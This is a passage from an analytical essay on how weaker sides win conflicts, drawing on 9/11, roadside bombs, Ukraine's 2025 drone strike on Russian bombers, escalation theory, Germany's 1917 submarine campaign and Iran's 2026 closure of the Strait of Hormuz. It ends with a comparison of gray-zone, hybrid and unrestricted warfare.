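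The change in approaches also explains little of the weak side's growing success. The French Defence Ministry's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), which summarizes the book based on the article, gives the weak side's share of victories as 11.8 percent in 1800–1849 and 51.2 percent in 1950–1999, a rise of about 39 percentage points. The article reports that the share of contests with differing approaches grew from 5.9 to 22.2 percent over almost the same period. Weak sides won about 24 percent of wars when the approaches matched and 63 percent when they differed. If those rates had stayed constant, the change in approaches would have raised the weak side's share of victories by only about 6 points (the 16.3-point increase in differing approaches multiplied by the 39-point gap in win rates). Most of the rise must have other causes, and Arreguín-Toft mentions the spread of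 modern small arms and the growth of nationalism as rival explanations.

### When the strong side changes its approach

A strong side can also change its approach. After the British captured one of the Boer capitals in South Africa in 1900, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. Guerrillas can't guard their own farms and families, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. The British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and they won the war. In the Caucasus, fighters vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya, so Russian troops cut down the forests, then used heavy artillery against the mountain strongholds.

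Arreguín-Toft thinks such methods can win a war but fail if the winner wants to govern the country afterward, and he cites Algeria. That gives an attacker a reason for restraint only if it needs something from the people it defeats.

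## Why do ordinary objects used as weapons surprise strong defenders?

Guerrillas usually need years to wear down a stronger enemy, but a weaker side can also do great damage in a single morning if it attacks with something its enemy sees every day and lets through, such as an airliner or a delivery truck. The Red team did this on a small scale in the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, when it fired missiles from commercial ships.

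Guards can't read intentions, so they mostly sort objects by type. An airport screener stops guns and lets umbrellas through. This is quick and works as long as an attacker needs a forbidden object. If he finds a harmful use for a permitted one, the screener can identify the object correctly and still let it through.

Searching everything is rarely practical. Suppose one truck in a million carries a weapon, and inspectors wrongly flag one harmless truck in a hundred. Even if they never miss a weapon, they will stop about 10,000 harmless trucks for each dangerous one. American airports had this problem with small knives. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, a 1993 proposal to ban all knives failed partly because the extra false alarms would have made checkpoint lines worse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't consider small knives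 menacing, and screeners who found one usually gave it back.

### Hijackers who didn't want to bargain

Nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners on 11 September 2001. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. Nearly 3,000 people died. The hijackers claimed to have bombs, but the FBI found no trace of explosives at the crash sites.

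Before the 9/11 attacks, the FAA worried more about bombs on aircraft than about hijacking, because nobody had hijacked a domestic flight in ten years. It taught crews to give hijackers what they asked for, land safely and leave the rest to the police. Decades of experience supported this, since the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But the advice assumed that hijackers wanted something they could collect only if the plane landed. One FAA official told the 9/11 Commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The training therefore didn't prepare crews for hijackers who were, in Huizinga's terms, spoilsports rather than cheats.

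The military plan failed for similar reasons. According to the 9/11 Commission, the procedure for hijackings was based on the assumptions that controllers could easily find the aircraft, that officials would have time to consult their superiors, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, had prepared for hostile aircraft coming from overseas.

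Many people had thought of the attack beforehand. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* collects examples:

- In 1995 a man involved in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a business jet full of explosives toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but had no mechanism for getting the president's orders on when to shoot. The exercise ended without a clear solution.
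- NORAD planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as too unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

In August 1999, FAA analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options, but they ranked it as a last resort because hijackers who died couldn't negotiate the release of prisoners. The analysts misjudged what al-Qaeda wanted, but they weren't unaware in the game theorists' sense, since they had already thought of the tactic.

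Clarke told the Commission that one more warning about suicide hijacking would have been hard to notice among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. The Commission replied that intelligence agencies already had a method for this, developed after Pearl Harbor, and had not really tried it on al-Qaeda:

1. Imagine how the enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out what signs the most dangerous plans would give.
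3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Prepare defenses, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The Commission believed that analysts who put themselves in al-Qaeda's place would soon have seen that its main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. They could then have watched for suspicious flight students. In July 2001 an FBI report raised concerns about possible terrorists training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director received a briefing on him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warnings.

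Looking for what an attacker needs is better than adding objects to a list, because many different plans may depend on the same scarce skill. But nobody knows whether this would have worked in 2001. Analysts might have come up with signs of many other plots and overlooked the flight students among them. The Commission warns that signals look much clearer after the event.

An attacker can use the same method on the defender. The hijackers reportedly had instructions to use items that checkpoints wouldn't detect, so someone on their side had studied the screening. Like Van Riper's knowledge of Blue, this knowledge is an advantage that a stronger side could also have, so the attacks give little support to the strong claim. They do support the weak claim, since a defense designed around past hijackings failed against a new kind.

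### Adapting within the hour

The passengers on the fourth plane, United 93, adapted faster than the authorities did. The second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. At 9:07 controllers in Boston asked the FAA's command center to get a warning to other aircraft, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that it did. At 9:19 a United Airlines dispatcher began warning his flights on his own initiative. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. The puzzled pilot asked him to confirm it at 9:26, two minutes before the hijackers attacked.

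Passengers and crew then phoned people on the ground and learned what had happened in New York. One caller said they voted on whether to fight. They rushed the cockpit at 9:57, 54 minutes after the second crash, and the hijackers brought the plane down about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The passengers had no new weapons or training, but they now knew that these hijackers did not intend to land, so they no longer had a reason to cooperate.

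### Roadside bombs and the price of an answer

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents attacked troops with homemade roadside bombs, which the military calls improvised explosive devices, or IEDs. American soldiers had to travel and move supplies on the same roads as everyone else, and they couldn't close or search every stretch.

American troops had already faced mines and booby traps in Vietnam, but the Pentagon's later spending suggests that it had still expected its ordinary vehicles to be safe enough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the Pentagon put $40 billion into vehicles designed to resist mines and ambushes. The organization set up to lead the fight against the bombs received a further $18 billion or more in fiscal years 2006 to 2011.

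That organization, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), was created in 2006, three years into the war. Until then, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009), no single body was responsible for coordinating the work. The Center for Public Integrity describes how a 12-person Army task force grew into an organization with 1,900 staff. The Pentagon had trouble listing its own projects. Time reported that when GAO surveyed them, JIEDDO failed to return the forms for 81 percent of its initiatives.

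GAO could document $4.8 billion of spending against IEDs in fiscal 2011, a figure it considered too low. Insurgents used 16,500 of these bombs against American forces in Afghanistan in 2011, which works out to about $290,000 of spending per bomb. The comparison is rough because some of the money went to research and other places. The count also includes bombs that soldiers found before they exploded, so it doesn't measure successful attacks.

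Spending on countermeasures may not have been the main reason attacks in Iraq declined. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes a congressional report that gave more credit to extra American troops, the Sunni tribes who turned against the insurgents, and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr. Insurgent attacks of all kinds had fallen, not just bombings, which supports that explanation. Meanwhile, bombings in Afghanistan increased.

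The congressional investigators also asked whether the Pentagon should create a separate organization for each new threat of this kind. Separate organizations would repeat the problem of sorting threats by object, because each would know one weapon well but none would be responsible for a new weapon that appeared later.

### Drones from inside the border

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian bomber bases with short-range drones that civilian trucks had carried close to the bases. Russia used the bombers there to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine and also kept them as part of its nuclear forces.

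Russia had good reason to expect attacks on its bombers. Ukraine had struck Engels, one of its main bomber bases, three times in December 2022 alone. TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* (2026) lists Russia's earlier precautions, including blast walls, decoys, and tires laid on the wings to confuse the image-matching systems of incoming missiles. Russia also relied on distance. Janes, a defense intelligence publisher, relayed Ukrainian government reports that Russia had moved up to six bombers from Engels to Ukrainka, a base about 6,000 kilometers from Ukrainian-controlled territory.

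A base's distance from the border protects it only against attacks that start outside the country. The SBU's drones took off inside Russia. Ukrainka was one of their targets, although no clear evidence of damage there emerged in the first days. Like NORAD in 2001, the Russian defenders had planned for a threat from outside.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft in Operation Spiderweb, far more than independent analysts could confirm as destroyed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compares several counts, including those by the Ukrainian groups CyberBoroshno and Dnipro Osint. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) gives its own count of bombers.

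| Who counted | What they counted | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | Aircraft hit | 41 |
| CyberBoroshno | Aircraft damaged, judged from video | 22 |
| Dnipro Osint | Aircraft destroyed or critically damaged, judged from satellite data | 15 |
| TWZ | Bombers certainly destroyed | 10, more likely 11 |

Some of the gap arises because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it. The drone may fail to explode, or do too little damage to show in satellite images. Two radar planes in the SBU's video may already have been out of service, since at least one lacked engines. Ten bombers is still a serious loss, because Russia stopped making both types decades ago.

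Russia moved aircraft quickly but took longer to build shelters. According to The Moscow Times (2025), satellite images indicate that all the Tu-160 bombers at two of the bases left in early June. The Barents Observer (2026) reports that builders had started on hangars at a northern fighter base by July 2025 and that several looked ready a year later. In June 2026 at least 17 bomber-sized shelters were still under construction at Engels. Work there had reportedly begun in April 2025, before the drone attack, so Russia had already recognized that its bombers needed cover but hadn't built it in time.

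### Why attackers use a surprise all at once

A new method loses much of its value once the defender has seen it. Suppose a method works 80 percent of the time against a defender who doesn't expect it, and 10 percent of the time once he has seen it. An attacker who tries it on four targets at once can expect 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 successes. If he attacks them one at a time, and the first attempt reveals the method, he can expect only 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1.

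That helps explain why al-Qaeda chose four flights due to leave within 25 minutes of one another, and why Ukraine attacked its targets on one day. The attack on United 93 failed after a delay. The plane took off more than 25 minutes late, and its hijackers waited 46 minutes after takeoff to attack, while the other teams attacked within half an hour. By the time they attacked, anyone with a phone could get the news from New York. This team also had four men instead of five, so the delay may not be the only reason it failed.

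Roadside bombs stayed useful to insurgents long after everyone knew about them. The insurgents could still surprise a patrol with the time and place of an attack, without needing a new method. In the earlier example of Blue and Red, Blue lost something because move Z existed and more because it didn't know about Z. By 2011 the United States knew all about roadside bombs, but it still suffered losses because insurgents could use them.

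### The failures that drop out of the record

These three cases are famous because the attacks worked, and histories of such cases make ingenious attacks look more reliable than they are. To judge how often they succeed, we would also need to count the failures, and nobody has a full list. Few people now remember the plot to bomb a dozen airliners at once that police in the Philippines uncovered in 1995. Many other plans must have failed because a machine broke or an accomplice got nervous, before any defender heard of them.

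Defenders can make the opposite mistake with failures they do see. In 1993 Ramzi Yousef and his accomplices set off a bomb in a rental van under the World Trade Center. It killed six people, though Yousef later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The FBI caught one of the plotters when he went back to the rental office for his $400 deposit. The 9/11 Commission thought the quick arrests and successful trials led people to underestimate the threat, because the public remembered the foolish accomplice rather than the capable bomb-maker.

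### One success and a whole war

Ukraine's drone attack took more than 18 months to prepare, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, but it did not stop Russia's bombing or decide the war. By his count, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine on the night of 13–14 May 2026. It might have launched more missiles if it had kept all its bombers.

A surprise attack can decide a war if the attacker can follow it up before the defender recovers, as Germany did in France in 1940. Al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks with fewer people than a full platoon and had no army to follow them up. Its main base was in Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered it. The 9/11 Commission found that before the attacks, officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations had regarded a full invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. American aircraft began bombing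 the country less than a month after the attacks, and the Taliban had lost power by the end of the year.

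## Does escalation rescue a side that is losing?

A side that escalates risks a response it can't withstand, especially if it is already losing and has less strength left. The September 11 attacks brought an American invasion that drove the Taliban, al-Qaeda's hosts, from power. Losing sides sometimes escalate anyway, as Germany did in 1917 when it set out to starve Britain with submarines, and as Iran did in 2026 when it closed the Strait of Hormuz.

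*Vertical escalation* raises the intensity of a conflict, as Van Riper wanted to do with nerve gas in Millennium Challenge. *Horizontal escalation* widens it to new places, targets or domains. One decision can do both. When Germany let its submarines sink any merchant ship near Britain without warning, it made the war at sea harsher and drew neutral countries' ships into it.

### Ladders and dice

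In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis in little more than name to uncontrolled, all-out nuclear war. He placed the threshold for nuclear use between rungs 20 and 21, with more than half the rungs above it. Kahn said a side has escalation dominance in a given stretch of the ladder if it would do better there than its opponent. A losing side therefore has a reason to climb only if it would do better on some higher rung than on its current one.

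Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor, and real opponents may not agree about the order of the rungs. A government that stops bombing and starts a blockade may think it has de-escalated, while the country that can no longer sell its oil may think it has escalated. Researchers who test language models in simulated nuclear crises face the same difficulty when they list the steps in order.

Schelling explained that a threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute isn't credible, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. But a country can create a small risk of a war neither side wants, and leave the opponent to decide whether to keep living with it. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

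In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling illustrated brinkmanship by changing the rules of chess. He added a fourth result, disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. If one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the center line, the referee rolls a die after each move, and a one brings disaster. Either player can end the danger by moving their piece back. If neither does, the chance of getting through four rolls without disaster is (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent.

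How much risk a player should accept depends on how much he would lose by retreating. Suppose he would lose 10 by retreating, 40 in a disaster, and nothing if the other player gives way first. If he is sure the other player will give way unless disaster comes first, he should hold on as long as the total risk of disaster is below 10/40, or 25 percent. A player who would lose only 2 by retreating should accept no more than 5 percent. A weaker country with more at stake can therefore outlast a stronger one. Unlike the players in Schelling's version of chess, though, nobody in a war knows the odds.

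### Leaders who gamble

So far each side has been a single player, but a country's leader may gain from a risk that is bad for the country. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analyzed this problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In an invented example, a leader who is losing a war can settle now or escalate, and escalation has a 20 percent chance of success.

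| | Leader | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | −10 | −10 |
| Escalate and succeed (20 percent) | +5 | +5 |
| Escalate and fail (80 percent) | −12 | −40 |
| Average result of escalating | −8.6 | −31 |

The leader's average is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 12 = −8.6, which is better than −10, so he escalates. The country's average is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 40 = −31, so settling is much better for it. The leader loses his position after any defeat, so a total defeat is only a little worse for him than a modest one. He gains by escalating whenever the chance of success is above about 12 percent, while the country gains only above 67 percent.

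Citizens can't easily see what their leader knew when he made a decision, so they tend to judge him by the result. Downs and Rocke point out that the threat of removal therefore discourages a leader from starting a reckless war, but gives him a reason to continue one that is going badly. If citizens promised him a safe retirement, so that his loss from settling was 5 instead of 10, he would settle. He would also have had less reason to avoid the war.

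In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argues that leaders of regimes between dictatorship and democracy have the most reason to gamble when they are losing a war. A dictator can often suppress the discontent that follows a modest defeat, and an elected leader usually loses only his office. The regimes in between shut much of the population out of power but can't fully repress it. Their leaders risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so a worse defeat adds little to their punishment. Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War.

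### Germany's five months

By the end of 1916 Germany was fighting a richer alliance, and the British naval blockade had left many Germans hungry. On 22 December Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, set out a calculation for winning the war with submarines:

1. Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping, including 3 million tons of neutral ships.
2. Submarines that attacked without warning could sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months.
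3. Fear would keep away two fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons.
4. Britain would lose 4.2 million of its 10.75 million tons, or 39 percent, and would have to ask for peace before the harvest of 1917.

Holtzendorff accepted that the United States might enter the war, but he expected Britain to give in before American troops could matter. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan but gave way at a meeting on 9 January 1917. The campaign began on 1 February.

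The submarines did better than Holtzendorff had promised. They sank more than 3 million tons between February and June, including well over 800,000 in April. Britain still didn't ask for peace. Many neutral ships stayed in port at first, but most went back to sea. The British government cut less important imports, had farmers plow up pasture to grow grain and, in May, began to group merchant ships in convoys with naval escorts. By September the submarines were sinking fewer than 400,000 tons a month.

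Holtzendorff estimated quite accurately what his own side could do, but much less accurately how Britain would respond. His plan depended on both estimates.

The United States broke off relations two days after the campaign began and declared war on 6 April. The submarines weren't the only reason, since Germany had also secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. About two million American soldiers had reached France by the end of the war. American money arrived sooner. In November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board had warned American banks against buying the Allies' short-term bills, and Britain was running out of ways to pay for its purchases. After April 1917 the American government itself lent the Allies money, so Germany's escalation relieved one of its enemy's most serious weaknesses.

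This looks like a gamble for resurrection, but Germany's leaders may simply have believed that the plan would almost certainly work. If they did, they would have chosen it even if they had cared only about the country. Holtzendorff didn't present it to them as a long shot. Goemans's theory could explain why they accepted a weak argument, but so could ordinary wishful thinking. Also, not all of them suffered the punishment they feared according to the theory. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands in November 1918, but Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had pressed for the campaign, became president of Germany in 1925.

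### Iran closes the strait

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and many senior commanders. Iran's air force and navy could not beat the attackers. On 4 March Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed.

The Strait of Hormuz is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. In 2025 it carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping* (Avcioglu, 2026). Iran was losing the air war. By firing on merchant ships, it moved the conflict to shipping and oil prices. US military chiefs had reportedly warned President Trump before the war that Iran might close the strait,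 but he expected Iran to give in first.

Iran didn't need to sink many ships. On 10 March it announced that it had mined the channels. In *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*, Viscovich, a retired American naval officer, argues that the extent of the minefields mattered less than what shipowners believed about them. He dates the effective closure to that announcement rather than to the declaration of 4 March.

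In a June essay for the *Iran War Series* of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), James Jackson takes this argument further. He writes that American ships had a near-perfect record of intercepting missiles, drones and small boats, but that three months into the war commercial traffic was still below a tenth of its earlier volume. He attributes this to the price of insurance. Even if a destroyer stops 99 missiles, an insurer still has to consider the chance that the hundredth will hit and that another will come tomorrow.

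Like a game, missile interception has a clear score, because a missile either hits or it doesn't. If Jackson is right, the Americans had almost the best possible score but could learn little from it about whether the strait was open. That supports the weak claim, with human crews instead of a game-playing program.

### Ships that disappeared and oil that returned

The two governments agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war. Avcioglu of Turkey's Anadolu Agency reports that crossings by commodity ships then rose to an average of 34 a day and peaked at 59 on 24 June. Fighting resumed in July. Fourteen such ships crossed on 8 July and only three on 16 July, according to Avcioglu's *Only 3 vessels transit Strait of Hormuz over past 24 hours* (2026). Traffic stayed low for the rest of the summer. Khaleej Times' *Gulf ship traffic via Strait of Hormuz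 hovers below 10-day average* (2026) reports five crossings on 25 August, and Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026) reports seven on 10 September.

These counts miss ships that turn off their transponders, the radio devices that report a ship's position, and more ships did so as the war went on. *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a naval information center's figure that visible crossings had fallen 94 percent from an earlier average of 138 a day. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) puts traffic in mid-November about 65 percent below its earlier level.

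Oil recovered far more than shipping as a whole. In August, 7.6 million barrels a day passed through the strait, 13.1 million fewer than before the war, according to IEA figures in Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). By November, Gulf countries other than Iran were exporting 18.4 million barrels a day of crude and fuel by all routes. gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026), a Reuters report, puts this at more than 83 percent of the prewar level. Crude exports alone had reached 88 percent, but refined fuel exports were still down by about a third.

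The American side achieved this partly by copying its opponent. gCaptain's *The U.S. Is Using an Iranian Smuggling Tactic* (2026) reports that the American military oversaw scores of secret transfers of oil from one ship to another, using drones and helicopters to guide the convoys. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*, an Associated Press story, describes how the system worked by late autumn:

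1. Tankers cross at night along the coast of Oman, under American protection, with their transponders and mobile phones off.
2. Outside the strait they pump their oil into other tankers waiting at a safe distance.
3. Those tankers carry it to Asia, while the first ones go back for more.

About two thirds of the region's oil left this way in November, and the other third went by pipeline to ports that ships can reach without using the strait. Freight to Asia cost as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times the earlier price.

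Iran responded with more attacks. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, had confirmed 56 incidents and 17 seafarers' deaths by mid-July and at least 147 incidents and 26 deaths by early December, so most of the attacks came after the June agreement collapsed. Iran also began to target the ships that help damaged tankers. Without tugs, a fire that a crew might have survived can destroy the ship. Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Now Attacking the Fleet of Tugboats Keeping Hormuz Open* reports that Iran blacklisted 26 service ships and that attackers had hit at least five such vessels since the war began.

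### The case that the closure worked

The IEA estimated that the closure had kept 2.8 billion barrels of oil from the market by November. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at $126 a barrel. The IEA expected the world to spend $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, a quarter (about $320 billion) more than in 2025.

The damage also gave the American government a reason to negotiate. When Trump declared the ceasefire over in July, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) described oil prices as a sensitive issue for him before the November congressional elections. In September, the two sides discussed a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade of Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Iran still had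 something the United States wanted, even though it had lost its leader and many of its commanders on the first day.

In *Contesting the Littoral Terrain*, Mann, a retired Indian general, explains this by unequal stakes, much as Mack explained Vietnam. Mann argues that Iran was fighting for its existence near its own coast, so it could bear losses that the United States would not. Iran didn't have to defeat the American navy if it could make the contest too long and expensive to continue.

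Jackson, Viscovich and Mann all wrote before oil exports recovered in the autumn. Jackson thought that no amount of further military skill would bring commerce back. Protected convoys brought back much of the oil, but the high freight rates and the missing ships support his view that convoys couldn't restore confidence.

### The case that it cost Iran more than it gained

The United States answered with a horizontal escalation of its own, blockading Iran's ports from April to June and again from mid-July. By 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, American forces had turned back 163 vessels. In November, the American command claimed it had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. The command is a party to the war, but independent figures also suggest severe damage. Iran entered the war with 136 million barrels of oil in distant storage, mostly aboard tankers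 near Malaysia and Singapore. The data firm Kpler reports that Iran had sold all of it, and the Associated Press expected Iran's oil revenue to reach zero as early as mid-December. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that collects press reports, puts the rial at a record low of more than 3 million to the dollar.

Iran only partly evaded the blockade. CBS News cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found about $1 billion of oil had slipped out of the Gulf, not counting exports by other routes.

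The closure also became less effective as buyers and producers adjusted. In November the IEA expected supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of the year, and Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that stocks grew by 52 million barrels in October. According to the IEA, cited in TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026), prices had risen less than the size of the disruption suggested because countries released emergency reserves, exporters found other routes, and other regions pumped more oil. Brent was at $88 in late November, according to Gulf News' *Brent drops to $88, WTI at $79*, but oil still cost about 30 percent more than before the war. Some of the adjustments will last, because Gulf countries plan to spend $20 billion to $30 billion on pipelines that avoid the strait, which would make a future closure less of a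 threat.

Hamidreza Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that continuing oil exports had weakened Iran's leverage and that the blockade was making its position harder to sustain. The bargain proposed in September supports his view, because Iran would have ended the closure partly to lift a blockade that the United States imposed only after it began.

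It's unclear whether Iran would have done better by leaving the strait open, because nobody knows how long the bombing would have lasted if oil had kept flowing. Iran's bargaining position was probably strongest in spring and early summer, when it had trapped most of the oil and was still selling the reserves it held at sea. By December, the blockade was hurting Iran, which had much less control over exports. The closure seems to have helped Iran at first, but keeping it up after July has probably done it more harm than good.

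Azizi thinks Iran may now risk a larger escalation before it weakens further. This resembles gambling for resurrection, but it doesn't require leaders who put themselves first. Even a country whose leaders and people want the same thing can have reason to take the risk early if waiting makes defeat more likely.

### When escalation helps

Escalation is more likely to help a side that has more at stake than its opponent, because it can accept more risk. But the harm also has to reach the people who can end the fight. Asia bought about 80 percent of the oil that used to pass through the strait, so much of the damage fell on countries that hadn't attacked Iran. The United States is a large oil producer and expected record output in 2026. Higher prices still hurt American drivers, but Iran had to impose huge costs on the rest of the world to put moderate pressure on Washington. People who escalated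 against an AI system would likewise need to find a kind of harm that affected its choices.

For escalation to rescue a losing side, the opponent must also lack a good way to escalate in return. Germany's enemies gained a powerful ally, and Iran's enemies had a navy that could blockade it. Such replies take time, so early results can mislead. Germany's submarines had their best month in April 1917, the same month the United States entered the war. A stronger side usually has more possible replies, which counts against the strong claim. The open action space that let Iran move the contest to shipping also let the United States block Iran's exports and use smugglers' methods.

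Finally, the side that escalates needs a way to stop. A threat to continue doing harm works only if the opponent believes that giving in will end the harm. According to *Пробив*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, Iran proposed a seven-day timetable in September in which the United States would act first and Iran would then reopen the strait. Mediators cut it to two days, and Iran's foreign minister later said that one day or even two hours would be enough if the United States accepted Iran's conditions. The obstacle was that, however short the timetable, each government would have to give up its leverage before it could be sure of the other, and the June agreement had already failed. On 4 December the head of Iran's security council said of its seven conditions, "No exceptions. No discounts", while Trump maintained that he didn't need a deal.

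Even an agreement wouldn't stop all the harm at once. Mines stay in the water until someone clears them, and insurers would wait for a period of calm before lowering their prices. Germany had a worse version of this problem, because calling off its submarines after April 1917 wouldn't have taken the United States out of the war. Meanwhile, a standoff keeps producing new risks, like the repeated die rolls in Schelling's chess. In early December officials told the Associated Press that Israel had again asked for American permission to strike Iran, and that the Trump administration had so far refused.

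## What do gray-zone, hybrid and unrestricted warfare add?

When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States knew who had done it and answered with a blockade. An attacker can avoid that kind of reply by keeping each act too small, ambiguous or hard to trace to justify one. Three of the best-known terms military writers use for this and related ways of fighting are unrestricted warfare, hybrid warfare and the gray zone. The writers who developed these terms were describing different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

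### Three doctrines

In *Unrestricted Warfare*, Qiao and Wang (1999), both senior colonels in the Chinese air force, asked how a country could fight a richer, better-armed opponent. They argued that war had expanded from using armed force to make an enemy submit to using any means, military or not, to make the enemy serve one's interests. They counted trade sanctions, currency speculation, hacking, smuggling and the setting of technical standards as ways of fighting. This is an extreme form of horizontal escalation.

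In their main example, the attacker secretly gathers capital and sets off a financial crisis in the enemy country. Viruses and hackers then shut down its electricity, traffic control, banking, telephones and news media, and people riot. Finally, the army comes in and increases the pressure until the enemy signs a humiliating peace treaty.

Qiao and Wang list 24 kinds of warfare, from atomic to ideological, and say that a commander can combine any of them with any other. That allows about 16.8 million combinations (2²⁴ − 1, counting single kinds), a closed list that a short program could print. But each kind of warfare is open-ended. Nobody can list every way to attack a country's finances, for example, and Qiao and Wang thought it a waste of effort to list every means.

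In a newspaper interview, Qiao said that in unrestricted warfare "there are no rules, with nothing forbidden". In their book, he and Wang are more cautious, pairing a principle of unlimited measures with one of limited objectives. A commander may choose any means, but his aims must stay smaller than his means. Qiao and Wang blame General Douglas MacArthur's failure in Korea on aims that grew too large.

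*Conflict in the 21st Century* (Hoffman, 2007), which grew out of research for the US Marine Corps, describes a more violent kind of opponent. Hybrid opponents combine conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime in the same area, and one unit may use several of these. Many earlier wars, such as Vietnam, also involved both regular troops and guerrillas, but the two usually fought in separate areas or formations. Hoffman's model was Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that fought Israel in 2006. Its fighters hid in villages as guerrillas do, but they also hit an Israeli warship with an anti-ship missile. An army that has prepared for guerrillas and missiles separately then has to deal with both at once.

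*Mastering the Gray Zone*, Mazarr's 2015 monograph for the US Army War College, is about states that want to avoid a war. In gray-zone conflict, as Mazarr describes it, a state pursues political aims through a coordinated campaign, uses mostly non-military tools, tries to avoid crossing lines that would lead to open war, and moves gradually. His leading example is China in the South China Sea, where it has built artificial islands on reefs and sent out fishing fleets and coast guard ships to support its claims.

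If a government orders an oil tanker to cut a neighbor's power cable with its anchor, that is gray-zone conflict for Mazarr and unrestricted warfare for Qiao and Wang. It isn't hybrid warfare in Hoffman's sense, because nobody is fighting. Hezbollah's missiles are part of hybrid warfare but are too violent for most of the gray zone. Only Qiao and Wang, who suggested that the financier George Soros might be a terrorist, include speculators who attack a currency for their own profit.

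### Acts that nobody is responsible for answering

Governments sort hostile acts into categories and give them to different institutions. Police deal with crime, armies with invasion and regulators with banks. International law has categories too. The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself against an "armed attack", and Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Mazarr notes that the International Court of Justice read the phrase narrowly when it held that Nicaragua's meddling in El Salvador didn't justify the use of force in self-defense.

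When an act falls between the categories, nobody may have clear authority to respond. Qiao and Wang give the example of a British 16-year-old who broke into an American air force research center's computers in 1994 and compromised 30 systems. The boy was playing a game, not waging war, but a foreign government could have done the same thing. American military networks suffered 230,000 intrusions that year, and Qiao and Wang doubted that anyone would ever know how many were organized attacks. It can also be hard to tell soldiers from civilians, as when ordinary trucks carried Ukraine's drones to Russian air bases.

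Unlike Blue, which didn't know about move Z in the earlier example, a government may know about a gray-zone move, and even watch it happen, but still have no reply that it is willing or legally able to make.

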